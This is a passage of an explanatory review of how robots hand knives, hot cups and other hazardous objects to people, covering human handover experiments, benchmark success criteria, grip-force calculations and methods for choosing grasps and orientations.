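# How robots hand sharp and dangerous objects to people

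## What happens in a handover, and what does a dangerous object change?

In a robot-to-human handover, a robot passes an object to a person. Robots that assist in kitchens, workshops and hospitals have to do this often, and many of the objects people need from them can cut or burn. People pass such objects to each other by habits they rarely put into words. A robot has to be programmed with these habits or learn them in training.

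When a cook asks a kitchen robot for a chef's knife, the robot is the giver and the cook is the receiver. The robot's arm picks the knife up from the counter, carries it over, holds it out and lets go once the cook has hold of it. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, divides a handover into two phases at the moment when the receiver first touches the object. The pre-handover phase covers the request, the grasp, the carrying and the presenting. The physical exchange runs from the first touch until the giver has fully released the object.

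The robot makes most of the choices that affect the knife's safety in the pre-handover phase. By the time the cook's fingers reach the handle, the robot has chosen where it holds the knife, which way the tip points and what path the blade took past the cook's arm. The main choice left is when to let go. If the gripper opens too early, the knife falls, and if it opens too late, the cook has to pull against it.

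Either the receiver or the giver can start a handover. A cook may ask for a knife, or a chef may hold out a spoon so that a sous chef will stir a sauce. Who starts it probably matters when the object is dangerous, because a person who didn't ask for a knife may not expect one and may be looking elsewhere.

The robot can also put the knife down on the board for the cook to pick up. This is an indirect handover. In a direct handover, both parties hold the object for a moment. Ortenzi and colleagues note that an indirect handover gives the receiver more freedom over timing and grip, while a direct one can save the receiver some movement. With a knife, an indirect handover also means that nobody's hand needs to be near the blade while the robot is moving it. However, it doesn't help a mechanic lying under a car, and almost all the robotics work in the review concerns direct handovers.

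### Who is responsible for what

When two people pass an object, the giver has to present it well, hold it steady and release it safely. The receiver has to get a stable grip and then do something with it. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude from studies of grip force (the squeeze that holds an object) and load force (the weight or pull that the grip must resist) that the giver looks after the object's safety and the receiver sets the timing. The giver squeezes harder than the load requires, so that the object cannot slip.

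"Safety" in that finding means not dropping the object. With a knife, the giver must also avoid injuring the receiver, which can happen even when the giver's grip is firm. The division of labour also works only if the giver can follow the receiver's timing, which people do partly by watching each other.

Strabala, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, describe a cognitive process that runs alongside the physical handover, in which the two parties settle what will change hands, when, and where. They filmed five pairs of strangers passing ten household items in a room furnished as a kitchen. Receivers made a grasping gesture to show they were ready significantly more often when the giver was carrying a cup, a pen or a tray with a glass of water on it. The researchers attribute this to receivers reassuring the giver, because these objects are worse to drop than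 a book. That explanation is plausible, but the study was small and none of the ten items had a blade.

### The vocabulary of the robot's side

An object's pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. If a knife is held 30 centimetres from the cook, its position is the same whether the tip points at the cook or at the wall, and only its orientation differs.

Many robots in these experiments hold things with a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that close toward each other. A person can turn a knife in the hand before offering it, but a robot with this simple gripper cannot change the angle between blade and wrist without putting the knife down. Handle-first presentation means offering an object with its handle toward the receiver and its blade or tip away. To do this, a robot with a parallel-jaw gripper usually has to pick the object up by the blade.

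The psychologist James Gibson coined the word affordance for an action that an object makes possible, such as being held by its handle. Affordances complicate handovers because the giver often has to avoid the part that is most natural to grasp. A person passing a screwdriver should hold it by the metal shaft, even though they would take the handle to drive a screw themselves. The post-handover task is what the receiver will do next with the object, such as chopping with a knife. A task-oriented handover presents the object so that the receiver can begin that task without adjusting their grip.

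Engineers can build this behaviour into a robot in several ways. They can write an explicit constraint, which is a condition that the robot's grasp, pose or motion must satisfy, such as never pointing the blade at the person. They can also use data to fit a learned policy, which maps sensor readings to robot actions. Some systems learn only one part, such as a contact map, which records or predicts where human hands touch an object's surface.

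A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a scene. *Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025) uses one to turn the request "I want to drill a hole" into an instruction that the robot should hold the drill's head and the person should take its handle. A separate optimiser then chooses the grasp. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy, built on a VLM, that outputs the robot's movements directly. It need not produce a written intermediate step that people can inspect.

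### Kinds of hazard

The hazard region of an object is the part that can injure on contact. Which handover decisions it affects depends on how it injures.

Edges and points are dangerous in a particular direction, so they affect where the robot holds the object and which way the object points. They also affect how the robot approaches the receiver, because a blade can cut a forearm well before the receiver reaches for the handle.

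A hot pan burns whoever touches the metal, whichever way it faces, so the most important decision is which part the robot leaves free. Ortenzi and colleagues give the example of presenting the handle of a cup of hot coffee. Unlike a human giver, a robot with a heat-resistant gripper can hold the hot body of the cup and leave the whole handle to the receiver. But a hot pan and a cold one can look the same to an ordinary camera.

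Spillable contents limit how far a robot can tilt an object and how fast it can move it. A full cup has to stay close to level, which restricts two of the three orientation numbers. The third, rotation about the vertical, remains free, so the robot can still turn the handle toward the receiver. In a preliminary experiment for *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer*, Morissette, Baghi and colleagues found that people took longer to hand over a full cup than an empty one.

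Tools that can switch on, such as drills and blenders, are hazardous when running but fairly harmless when off, so handing one over involves deciding whether to make it safe first, which a knife does not require. The handle-first rule can also create a danger with these tools. A power drill's trigger is on its handle, so the grip that suits the receiver's next task puts their finger where it can start the motor while the robot is still holding the other end. The robot's grasp and the timing of its release both have to allow for that. In *Task-Agnostic Adaptation for Safe Human-Robot Handover* (2022), an industrial arm delivered a power drill to a person who raised a palm to ask for it. The paper reports as its safety result that the distance between robot and human stayed above a set margin, which does not address the risk from the trigger.

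In *A Database for Kitchen Objects*, Leusmann, Oechsner and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate how dangerous kitchen objects felt. Each person rated ten of the 153 objects. When respondents imagined a robot using the object beside them, they rated a matchbox and a blow torch as more dangerous than every knife. The perceived danger index (PDI) uses these ratings to describe, on a scale from 0 to 100, how dangerous people judge an object to be when a robot handles it. A chef's knife scores 70.8, a coffee cup 34.7 and a sponge 7.4.

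All of this assumes that the robot can tell what it is holding. Ortenzi and colleagues warn that a robot may find it hard to assess the danger an unknown object poses to the receiver.

### Two senses of "convention"

A convention can be a regularity in how people act. In the study by Strabala and colleagues, givers turned the object to make it easier to take in 24 handovers, or 30% of those involving a cup, pot, book or newspaper. For example, a giver might rotate a cup so that the receiver could reach the handle. The tendency is real but weak, and presumably few receivers mind being handed a newspaper the wrong way round.

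A handover convention can also be a social norm, and breaking it alarms the receiver even if nobody is hurt. According to Ortenzi and colleagues, offering a knife by the handle is safer, and people also find it more acceptable than a blade thrust toward them, which can suggest hostile intent. They cite earlier work for this point and do not test it themselves.

In the kitchen survey, Leusmann and colleagues found that danger ratings for the same object rose by about 16 points when respondents imagined a robot using it instead of themselves, and by less than 2 when they imagined another person. They point out that people may still perceive danger even when force sensors and collision detection keep them safe. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), a questionnaire for measuring how dangerous a robot seems, starts from a similar case, a home robot that moves too quickly near someone while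 holding a knife.

In *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025), 48 people adjusted a real robot's speed and stopping distance until its approach felt comfortable. They chose a slower approach and a more distant stop for scissors, a carving fork and a chef's knife than for harmless objects, even though the handle already faced them. Presenting the handle first therefore does not remove all the unease. Participants pressed a button on the robot's arm instead of taking the object, so the result applies only to the approach, not to the exchange.

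In the *Intent-Handover* experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 30 people receive everyday objects from a robot with parts of its software switched off. When the robot ignored which part of the object the person would need, its competence rating fell from 5.8 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, while its benevolence rating hardly changed. When it ignored the position of the receiver's hand, perceived safety fell from 6.1 to 4.7. People seem to have seen an awkward grasp as incompetence and a gripper that came too close as a threat. The study did not compare blade-first with handle-first presentation, so it is unclear which way people would see a knife offered blade-first. Its example of a bad grasp, a robot holding scissors by the blade, is puzzling because that hold leaves the handles free.

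### What the experiments have tested

The 2020 review also counted the objects used in handover experiments with real robots. The vast majority of papers used a single object class. Cylindrical objects such as bottles were used most often, followed by boxes, probably because these shapes are easy to grasp and common in daily life. *Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2020), which concerns robots taking objects from people, also describes the field's limited variety of objects as a problem.

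A closed bottle is easy to hand over because it has no hazard region and the receiver can take it from nearly any side. An experiment with bottles can therefore show that a robot reaches the right place and lets go at a reasonable moment, but it provides very little evidence of whether the robot holds the correct end of an object or points it the correct way. Few protocols had the receiver use the object afterwards, so a handover could count as a success even if the robot presented a tool awkwardly. As a remedy, Ortenzi and colleagues proposed choosing objects that call for different types of human grasp. That would add variety, but a set of test objects could meet the requirement without containing anything sharp.

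The picture has improved since, though less than the object counts suggest. Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026), in *R2HandoverSim*, a simulation benchmark from the same group as *Intent-Handover*, report that studies now use anything from one item to more than 30. Their own set has 16, including screwdrivers, drills and a knife. For objects with a functional end, a simulated handover succeeds if it passes five checks:

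- The robot can find a collision-free path to the handover pose, counting the held object as something that can collide.
- Some part of the object enters a sphere of 10 centimetres' radius in front of the receiver's palm.
- The object fits within the gripper's 85-millimetre opening.
- The gripper's fingers stay off the region meant for the receiver.
- The receiver's hand does not touch the robot's arm or gripper.

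None of these checks covers which way a sharp edge points. Suppose the robot holds a knife by the middle of the blade and stops with the tip a few centimetres from the receiver's palm. Its fingers are off the handle, part of the knife is inside the sphere, and nothing has touched the receiver's hand, so the handover could count as a success under the published definitions.

The benchmark's trials with 30 people are another reason to be cautious about such scores. The method with the fewest hand contacts in simulation received the lowest rating for perceived safety, a mean of 2.4 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to grasps that intruded on the part the receiver wanted, but the method also failed more often than the others on the real robot, which may partly explain the low rating. A 3D-printed stand held awkward objects such as the knife and exposed the region where the robot was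 supposed to grip, so the setup partly determined where the robot would hold the knife.

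## How do people hand each other sharp and hazardous things?

People might offer a knife by its handle for two reasons. One is usability, because the receiver needs the handle to cut. The other is hazard avoidance, because the blade can injure the receiver. When the receiver is a cook about to chop onions, both reasons lead to the same handover, so watching it cannot show which one motivated the giver.

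The two explanations predict different behavior when the receiver doesn't need the handle. If givers turn a knife round only to make it easier to use, they have little reason to do so when they know it is going into the dishwasher, but if they are avoiding the hazard, they will turn the blade away regardless. Anyone who bases a robot's handovers on human examples needs to know which of these habits the examples contain. Experiments on people show fairly well how usability affects handovers, but they are much less informative about hazards, partly because most of the objects in them were harmless.

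### The receiver's next task

Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues (2019), in *On the choice of grasp type and location*, had 17 pairs of people pass 17 objects, including pens, glasses, bottles, a key and a screwdriver. None had a cutting edge. The giver first worked alone, picking up each object and doing two tasks with it. One was always to put the object on a box, and the other was specific to the object, such as pouring out its contents or fitting it into a hole. The giver then passed the same objects to a partner, who did the same two tasks. Both people knew the task in advance.

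The researchers labelled 5,202 grasps from video. They classed grasps that involved the palm or the base of the fingers as power grasps, and those that used only the outer two segments of the fingers as precision grasps. When givers did the object-specific task alone, 42.2% of their grasps were power grasps. When they passed the object to someone else for that task, the share fell to 18.9%. For the task of putting the object on the box, the share of power grasps fell from 29.8% to 20.9%.

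A precision grasp leaves more of the object free for the receiver to hold. Cini and colleagues suggest that it also helps the giver feel the receiver taking hold, because fingertips are very sensitive. Givers also moved their hands toward the ends of many objects. Receivers grasped the objects much as the givers had when working alone, so the handover usually left them with a comfortable working grip.

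The result is clearest for the two objects with a handle, the key and the screwdriver. The table shows the share of trials in which the giver held them by the handle.

| Situation | Key | Screwdriver |
|---|---|---|
| Giver alone, puts the object down | 45.1% | 100% |
| Giver alone, uses the object | 100% | 100% |
| Giver passes it, receiver puts it down | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| Giver passes it, receiver uses it | 5.9% | 21.6% |

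Givers left a key's handle free in 94% of the handovers in which the receiver had to use the key. Since nobody is afraid of a key, usability alone can lead people to present objects handle-first. This behavior seems to disappear easily when there is no practical reason for it. When the receiver only had to put the key down, most givers kept the handle for themselves. They did the same with the screwdriver in 61% of such handovers, which left the receiver to take it by the shaft. The screwdriver was the nearest thing to a pointed tool in the experiment, though it is only a mild hazard.

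The experiment probably exaggerates how considerate people are. Participants had to use one hand and avoid turning objects in their fingers, so a receiver who got a key by the wrong end could not easily correct it. That gave the giver a stronger reason than usual to present it properly. Participants also handed over objects to be put down before they handed over objects to be used, so givers had more practice by the time they left the handles free. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 84% to 6%, but it may have contributed.

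Psychologists call this kind of adjustment second-order planning, which means shaping a movement to suit the next task as well as the present one. Ortenzi and colleagues point out in their review that in a handover, someone else does the next task. The giver has to predict what the receiver will do and how they will want to hold the object. A giver who doesn't know the next task has much less information to base that prediction on.

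### Scissors and knives

In *ContactDB*, Brahmbhatt, Ham and colleagues (2019) recorded where people's hands touched 50 household objects. They 3D-printed the objects in white plastic, which holds the warmth of a hand long enough to photograph. Each of 50 participants picked up an object, held it for five seconds and gave it to an experimenter wearing an insulating glove. The experimenter put it on a turntable in front of a thermal camera, and the warm patches formed a contact map. Participants grasped 48 of the objects as if to hand them off and 27 as if to use them.

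When told to cut with the scissors, all participants touched the handles and none touched the blades. When told to hand the scissors off, 60% touched the blades and 38% touched the handles. Similarly, 38% touched the hammer's head when told to hand it off, and none did when told to use it.

Participants also grasped a knife under both instructions, but the knife is missing from the published table of percentages. Brahmbhatt and colleagues write in their introduction that people typically hold a knife by the blunt side of the blade to hand it off. They give no count, so this is weaker evidence than the scissors figures.

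In the experiment, 60% of people held plastic scissors by the blades, but their reason is unclear. The blades could not cut anyone, and the experimenter was only going to put the scissors on a turntable, so neither hazard avoidance nor usability gave participants a reason to hold them that way at the time. They may have been following a habit they formed with real scissors, and either concern could have led to that habit. The experiment also found that 38% touched the handles, and a giver who holds the handles leaves the blades for the receiver. Perhaps fewer people would do this with sharp steel scissors, but the experiment cannot show that.

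Contact maps also omit which way the object pointed, so they cannot show where the tip of a knife was aimed. Systems such as *ContactHandover* (2024) still use contact data as a proxy for receivers' preferences, because few other large records of human grasping exist in this form.

*Characterization of handover orientations used by humans* (Chan, Pan and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment on which way people turn objects when handing them over. Twenty people, working in pairs, passed 20 common objects, including a knife, a fork, scissors and a screwdriver, while cameras tracked each object's orientation at the moment of transfer. Each object lay at a random angle on one of three tables before the giver picked it up. Givers first passed the objects without any instructions on how to do it. Later the researchers asked them to pass the objects in the way that was easiest for themselves,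 and also in the way that was most comfortable and convenient for the receiver, considering what the object was for.

Comparing these orientations takes some mathematics, because rotations do not average like ordinary numbers. The plain average of 1° and 359° is 180°, which points the opposite way from both. The researchers instead defined the mean orientation R̄ as the one with the smallest total angle of rotation to all the observed orientations R₁, R₂ and so on. They then looked for the direction within each object that people kept most consistent, which they named its affordance axis:

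v* = argmin over v of Σᵢ arccos( R̄v · Rᵢv )

Here v is a direction fixed in the object. R̄v is where that direction points in the room under the mean orientation, and Rᵢv is where it points under the orientation that person i used. The chosen v minimizes the sum of the angles between R̄v and Rᵢv across people. For a mug, this axis runs roughly upward through the base, and for a hammer it runs along the handle.

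*Research on Affordance-Focused Learning and Generalization through Observation of Proper Handovers*, the doctoral work of the study's first author, Chan, reports the results in full. The key comparison is between how far a person's axis moved between two instructions and how far people differed from the mean when they were all considering the receiver, which measures ordinary scatter. The table shows both angles in degrees for five of the objects.

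| Object | Scatter when considering the receiver | Change from default to considering the receiver | Change from easiest for giver to considering the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 42.3 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
| Scissors | 29.8 | 56.0 | 74.8 |
| Screwdriver | 38.3 | 58.6 | 79.0 |
| Hammer | 36.7 | 67.8 | 95.2 |
| Mug | 11.1 | 12.6 | 19.2 |

For the scissors, screwdriver and hammer, both changes were significantly larger than the scatter. People evidently knew how to present these tools considerately but often did so only when asked. This fits the finding by Cini and colleagues, since Chan's receivers also had no task to do with the objects.

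The knife was an exception, because its default orientation did not differ significantly from the considerate one (p = 0.148), although the orientation that was easiest for the giver did. Chan attributes this to the risk of injury. Givers tended to point the tip away from the receiver when being considerate, and did much the same by default. This is the most direct evidence here that people treat a blade as a special case without being told to.

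It is not strong evidence, though. Between the default and considerate conditions, the knife's axis moved almost as much (54.4°) as the scissors' axis (56.0°). The test results differed mainly because considerate givers varied more in how they oriented the knife. With 20 participants and that much scatter, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The scatter might itself be a sign of hazard avoidance. To make a knife easy to use, a giver has to point the handle toward the receiver's hand. Givers who mainly want to avoid the hazard only have to keep the blade from pointing at the receiver, so they can point it left, right or back at themselves. Their orientations would then vary a good deal, as they did with the knife. But orientations varied even more with a pen (50.1°), so this is at best a suggestion.

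Chan's instructions also assume that givers know what receivers would like. A later and larger study, *Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover*, starts from the concern that givers' and receivers' preferences will not always match. If they don't, a robot that copies how people give things may be copying what suits the giver. The study paired 32 people into 96 combinations and covered 204 objects.

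### Things that spill

Givers in Chan's experiment handed over the mug, plate and teapot upright in more than 85% of cases, whatever the instruction. When suiting themselves, givers took the mug by its handle or rim in more than half of the handovers and did not turn the handle toward the receiver, but when considering the receiver, they presented the handle more than 75% of the time.

Chan's results show that people keep containers level when handing them over, but not how much of this is caution. Chan concludes that safety matters more to people than the giver's or receiver's comfort, since tilting a full mug would spill it. That may be right, but the discussion implies that the mug was empty, so the participants would have been acting on habit. Keeping a mug upright is also the easiest way to lift it.

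Morissette and colleagues tested a real hazard by having two people pass an eight-ounce paper cup across a table, either empty or filled to the brim with water. The researchers marked on video when each person touched and released the cup. Passing the full cup took longer, and part of the extra time came while both people were holding it.

In a second set of handovers, one participant wore a touch sensor between the index and middle fingers. The sensor contained a soft gel pad and a camera that filmed how the pad deformed. The deformation rose sharply around the moment of release with both cups, but the peak was narrower with the full cup, which the researchers interpret as a more careful transfer.

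The slower handover has at least three possible explanations. People may have been more cautious because a spill would be unpleasant. They may have had to move slowly to keep a brimming cup level, a constraint the researchers mention. The full cup was also heavier, and Ortenzi and colleagues report from other research that an object's mass affects how long the exchange takes. Testing a sealed cup with the same amount of water would have helped to separate these explanations. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor a statistical test, and it plots only three handovers for each cup with the sensor. It is reasonable to conclude that people pass full cups more slowly, but not that they would pass a knife more slowly, since a knife has no contents to keep level.

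### Where usability and hazard avoidance disagree

The two explanations predict different behaviour in some everyday situations that none of these experiments included.

Handing over a knife that the receiver will lay in a drawer would test whether givers avoid hazards, because the receiver can put it away while holding almost any part of it. If givers treated the knife as they treated the screwdriver, more than half would hold the handle and offer the blade. If they were avoiding the hazard, they would still offer the handle, or at least turn the edge and tip away from the receiver. A knife block would be a less useful test, because the receiver needs the handle to slide the blade in.

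A bare razor blade has no handle. Suppose it has one sharp edge and a blunt back, and the receiver wants to scrape paint with it. The receiver needs to hold the back, so a giver who puts usability first would leave it free, and would then have to pinch the blade by its short ends or touch the edge. A giver who is avoiding the hazard would more likely put the blade on the table, even though this is less convenient for the receiver.

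A person who is handed a piece of broken glass will throw it away, and no part of the glass is better to hold for that than another, so usability doesn't help the giver decide how to hold it. To avoid the hazard, the giver should wrap the glass or ask the other person to hold out the bin, so that nobody has to take it by hand.

The razor blade and the glass also show that human givers have to protect their own fingers, which is presumably why they hold a knife by the blunt side of its blade. Recorded human grasps therefore reflect a compromise between protecting the giver's hand and protecting the receiver's, which a robot's gripper does not need to make.

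Existing data are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. Cini and colleagues changed the receiver's task but used nothing sharp. Chan's participants and those in the contact recordings handled objects shaped like sharp tools, but the researchers did not vary what the receiver would do with them. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary both sharpness and the receiver's task, for instance by having people pass a sharp knife and a blunt copy, each sometimes for cutting and sometimes for putting away. So far, usability has much better experimental support than hazard avoidance, which is supported by one ambiguous result for a knife and by common sense.

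### Operating rooms

Many surgical teams have stopped passing scalpels by hand. A nurse puts the scalpel in a neutral zone, which is a tray or an agreed area near the patient, and the surgeon picks it up from there and returns it the same way. This indirect handover is meant to keep two people from holding the same blade at once.

Surgical teams that use a neutral zone, where the nurse sets down a sharp instrument for the surgeon to pick up, give up some convenience for safety. A nurse who places a scalpel directly in the surgeon's hand can deliver it in a working grip while the surgeon keeps watching the wound. With a neutral zone, the surgeon usually has to look away to pick it up. However, the neutral zone is a deliberate workplace rule, so it doesn't show what people do spontaneously.

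The laboratory studies cannot show how many injuries a neutral zone prevents, because none of them counted injuries or compared passing an object with putting it down. Injury records from real operations are the relevant evidence, but teams may abandon the neutral zone when an operation becomes urgent, and urgent operations probably cause more injuries anyway. Simply comparing injury rates with and without a neutral zone could therefore overstate how much it protects people. The neutral zone also leaves some risks, since the nurse and the surgeon both still handle the scalpel, and either could reach into the tray at the wrong moment.

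## How does a robot choose where to hold a knife and which way to point it?

To hand someone a knife, a robot has to choose where to grip it and which way to point it, and each choice restricts the other. The receiver can't grab any part the gripper covers. Once the gripper has closed, the robot can point the knife only in directions its wrist can turn it.

For example, a robot might hand someone a 0.2 kg kitchen knife with a 20 cm blade and a 12 cm handle. The robot faces the receiver and holds the knife out level between them.

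### The handle's direction does not settle the edge's

Two arrows describe how the knife is turned. Arrow a runs along the knife from the tip to the end of the handle. Arrow e runs across the blade from the blunt spine to the edge, at right angles to a. If d is the horizontal direction from the robot to the receiver, handle-first presentation requires

a = d

Aiming an arrow takes two angles, just as a bearing and an elevation aim a telescope. The condition therefore fixes two of the three numbers that make up an orientation. The third is roll, the rotation of the knife about its own long axis. If the roll angle ρ is zero when the edge faces down, the edge points along

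e = −cos ρ · u + sin ρ · s

where u is up and s is sideways. The edge faces the floor at 0°, the side at 90° and the ceiling at 180°. The handle points straight at the receiver in all three cases, so a robot that checks only the handle would accept any of them.

A cook who takes the knife with its edge down can start chopping, but with the edge up, the cook first has to turn the knife over. Edge down is therefore a sensible default for a task-oriented handover. It isn't always the safest choice, because a hand that comes from below and overshoots the handle will touch the edge. None of the experiments described below tested how receivers respond when the blade is rolled to different angles.

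Chan illustrates a good knife handover with the tip pointing at the floor. This pose also leaves the handle free and keeps the tip away from the receiver, but the handle points at the ceiling, so a = u. Rotating the knife about its long axis turns the edge in a horizontal plane, and at some angles the edge faces the receiver. A rule for this pose needs a second condition, such as e · d ≤ 0, which excludes the angles where the edge points toward the receiver's side. This condition excludes nothing for the level knife, because e · d is zero at every roll. An engineer who wants that knife's edge to face down has to require e = −u instead.

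### Holding a knife by the blade

To leave the whole handle free for the receiver, the robot has to grip the blade. A two-finger gripper must press on the flat sides, because closing across the blade's width would put one finger on the edge. This is awkward when the knife is lying flat on a counter, because a finger can't get between the blade and the surface. That may be one reason Zhang and colleagues used a printed stand to hold the knife in their trials.

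Gripping the blade also gives the handle leverage over the gripper. Torque, the turning effect of a force, is the force multiplied by its distance from the pivot. Suppose that the knife balances where the blade meets the handle, as many chef's knives roughly do, and that the robot grips the middle of the blade, 10 cm from that point. The knife weighs 0.2 × 9.81 = 1.96 N, so the torque from its weight is

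1.96 N × 0.10 m = 0.20 N·m

The middle of the handle is 16 cm from the grip. If the receiver pulls sideways there with 5 N, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, the pull adds

5 N × 0.16 m = 0.80 N·m

The squeeze that the robot needs depends on how each torque moves the blade between the fingers. The blade may swivel like a propeller about the line that joins the two fingertips, in which case only friction resists it. For two round pads of radius r that press evenly with force F, with a friction coefficient μ, the largest torque they can resist is

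T = 2μF × (2r/3)

The blade may instead tilt and lever the fingers apart. The pads then resist by pressing at opposite ends, and the limit is T = F × 2r if the fingers give way at force F rather than lock. With pads 2 cm across and μ = 0.5, a plausible value for rubber on dry steel, the grip can resist three times as much torque from levering as from swivelling.

The knife's roll about its long axis determines how its weight and a sideways pull act on the grip. When the edge faces down, the fingers close horizontally, so the weight swivels the blade and the sideways pull levers the fingers apart. When the edge faces sideways, the fingers close vertically, so the weight levers them apart and the sideways pull swivels the blade. The table gives the minimum grip force for each case.

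| Where the robot grips, and roll | Squeeze to resist the weight | Squeeze to resist the 5 N sideways pull |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the blade, edge down | 29 N | 40 N |
| Middle of the blade, edge sideways | 10 N | 120 N |
| 2 cm from the handle, edge down | 6 N | 20 N |
| 2 cm from the handle, edge sideways | 2 N | 60 N |

These figures are rough, and a real grip needs a margin because both loads act at once. They still show that leverage matters far more than weight. A squeeze of about 2 N would stop the knife from sliding straight down, but the grip at the middle of the blade needs 40 N or more. For a sideways pull, holding the edge down also reduces the squeeze needed to a third. If the blade is wet and the friction coefficient halves, the swivelling figures double, so the 120 N becomes 240 N.

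A grip close to the handle reduces all of these figures and covers the part of the edge nearest the receiver's fingers. However, it leaves only 1 cm between the pads and the handle, so the receiver's hand may touch the gripper. If the gripper squeezes with 40 N, friction would also hold the knife against a straight pull of up to 40 N, so the robot has to loosen its grip when the receiver takes over.

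### Labelling the parts

The most direct way to get handle-first presentation is for a person to label the handle. Aleotti and Caselli (2014), in *An Affordance Sensitive System for Robot to Human Object Handover*, present a system of this kind. The problem was fairly new at the time. Micelli (2013), in *Toward Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, lists objects' grasp affordances among three aspects of handovers that researchers had rarely investigated. As Chan describes it, the part-based method works as follows:

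1. A person labels the place on each object where the receiver should take hold.
2. The robot divides the object into parts by its shape.
3. It generates possible grasps on every part that doesn't contain the label. It keeps those with force closure, which means that the contacts can resist a push or twist in any direction.
4. It presents the object with the labelled place toward the receiver.

For the knife, the label is on the handle, so the method places the grasps on the blade and turns the handle toward the receiver. It gets this right without any information that the blade is sharp, because the robot grips the part without the label. The last step imposes the same condition as a = d, so it does not determine the roll. Force closure alone does not favour a grip near the handle either, since both grips in the table can resist the torques if the fingers squeeze hard enough.

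Chan also reports a user study by Aleotti and colleagues, in which a robot handed people a hammer and a detergent bottle. Participants felt safer and took the object sooner when the robot presented the handle. This suggests that being offered the handle matters to receivers even when the object can't cut them, but it doesn't show how much more it matters with a blade.

Chan also describes work by Kim and colleagues, who gave similar labels to a planner for a two-armed robot. The planner looks for parallel flat surfaces to grip, such as the two sides of a knife blade. It can also have the robot pass the object from one hand to the other in mid-air to turn it the right way.

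Both systems need labels for every object. Aleotti and colleagues suggested that the method could handle new objects with the help of a program that classifies them by the shape of their parts. According to Chan, they found that this program could mistake a pair of pliers for a table.

### Averaging what people do

Chan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *An Affordance and Distance Minimization Based Method for Computing Object Orientations*, worked from recorded human handovers instead of labels. The method builds on the mean orientation and affordance axis from Chan's earlier experiment. Given recorded orientations R₁, R₂ and so on, Chan's thesis defines the mean orientation R̄ by this cost function:

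R̄ = argmin over R of Σᵢ d(R, Rᵢ), where d(R, Rᵢ) = arccos( (tr(R⁻¹Rᵢ) − 1) / 2 )

Each R is a rotation matrix, a three-by-three grid of numbers that describes how the object is turned. The product R⁻¹Rᵢ is the rotation from one orientation to the other. The trace, written tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For a rotation through an angle θ, the trace is 1 + 2 cos θ, so the arccosine gives θ.

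R̄ is a complete orientation, so it specifies the knife's roll as well as the direction of the handle. Suppose three people all point the handle at the receiver, one with the edge down, one with it sideways and one with it up. The rotations from edge down to the three recordings add up to 0° + 90° + 180° = 270°. From edge sideways, they add up to 90° + 0° + 90° = 180°, the minimum, so the robot would offer the knife with its edge sideways. The formula adds angles, not squared angles, so it behaves like a median and one odd recording has limited influence.

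The cost function can fail badly when people follow two different habits. For example, half of a group might hold the knife level with the tip 80° to the left of the receiver, and the other half with the tip 80° to the right. For each left-right pair, the rotations add up to 160° from either habit and from every orientation between the two, including one with the tip pointing straight at the receiver. That orientation therefore has the same cost as the ones people used.

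To deal with poor data, Chan and colleagues use the affordance axis to judge the quality of a set of recordings, and they combine it with random sample consensus, a standard technique for data with outliers. The technique repeatedly fits a result to a small random sample and keeps the result that agrees with the most data. With the two groups of givers, a robot using it would probably adopt one habit and offer the knife with its tip to one side. In their tests, the distance-minimising mean did better than two other ways of averaging, and the method distinguished good sets of recordings from poor ones.

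The quality check assumes that givers are more consistent when they consider the receiver, and Chan's thesis supports this. Averaged over the 20 objects, the affordance axis deviated from its mean by 27.1° when givers considered the receiver, 33.7° when they had no instructions and 38.1° when they suited themselves. But a single cut-off wouldn't work because objects differ so much. Givers who considered the receiver varied far more with the knife than givers who suited themselves did with the mug (17.7°).

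Another difficulty is that rolling an object about its affordance axis doesn't move the axis, so the spread of the axis doesn't reflect roll. If the axis ran along the knife, recordings in which the handle always faced the receiver would look consistent even if the edge pointed a different way each time.

### Easy to reach, or right for the object

A robot could also choose the presentation that is easiest for the receiver to take. Cakmak and colleagues (2011), in *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations*, compared this approach with learning from examples. In Chan's summary of the two methods, the first used a planner to generate possible presentations and a model of the human body to simulate how a person could take the object. It scored each presentation based on the number of ways to take the object, and chose the one with the highest score. In the second, people supplied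 good and bad examples for each of five objects, either by judging presentations shown to them or by adjusting the robot's pose on a computer. The robot then worked out a good presentation from those examples.

The planned presentations were easier to reach, but people found the learned ones more natural, appropriate and usable. Chan attributes this to the planner's lack of information about what objects are for. For example, a plate held on its edge may be easy to take, but people find it odd.

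The same omission could be dangerous with a knife. If the planner treats every surface as something to hold, the receiver has 20 cm of blade to grip but only 12 cm of handle, so the planner could give a higher score to holding the handle and presenting the blade. To prevent this, someone would have to mark the blade as off limits or supply examples in which people reject it. Chan gives the time needed to collect examples for every object as the main weakness of the learned method.

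### How the robot's grasp affects the next task

These studies of presentation ended once the person had the object. In *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality* (2020), Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues had the receiver use it. A robot arm with a three-fingered hand passed five objects to 22 people who had little or no experience with robots. Each person took the object with the right hand and did a task with it as quickly as possible, such as turning a screw half a turn or cutting a plasticine cylinder with 3D-printed scissors.

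The robot used two grasps for each object. One came from a standard planner that accounted only for stability. The researchers chose the other manually, based on their earlier study of people, to leave the handle or other working grip free so that the receiver could start the task at once. Each participant received each object three times with each grasp, for a total of 660 handovers.

A robot that optimises stability without considering the receiver will usually grasp the handle. The researchers used the planner to simulate 100 grasps per object. For every object except the mustard bottle, more than 73% of the grasps covered at least some of the part that the person needed to hold. For the bottle, more than 66% did.

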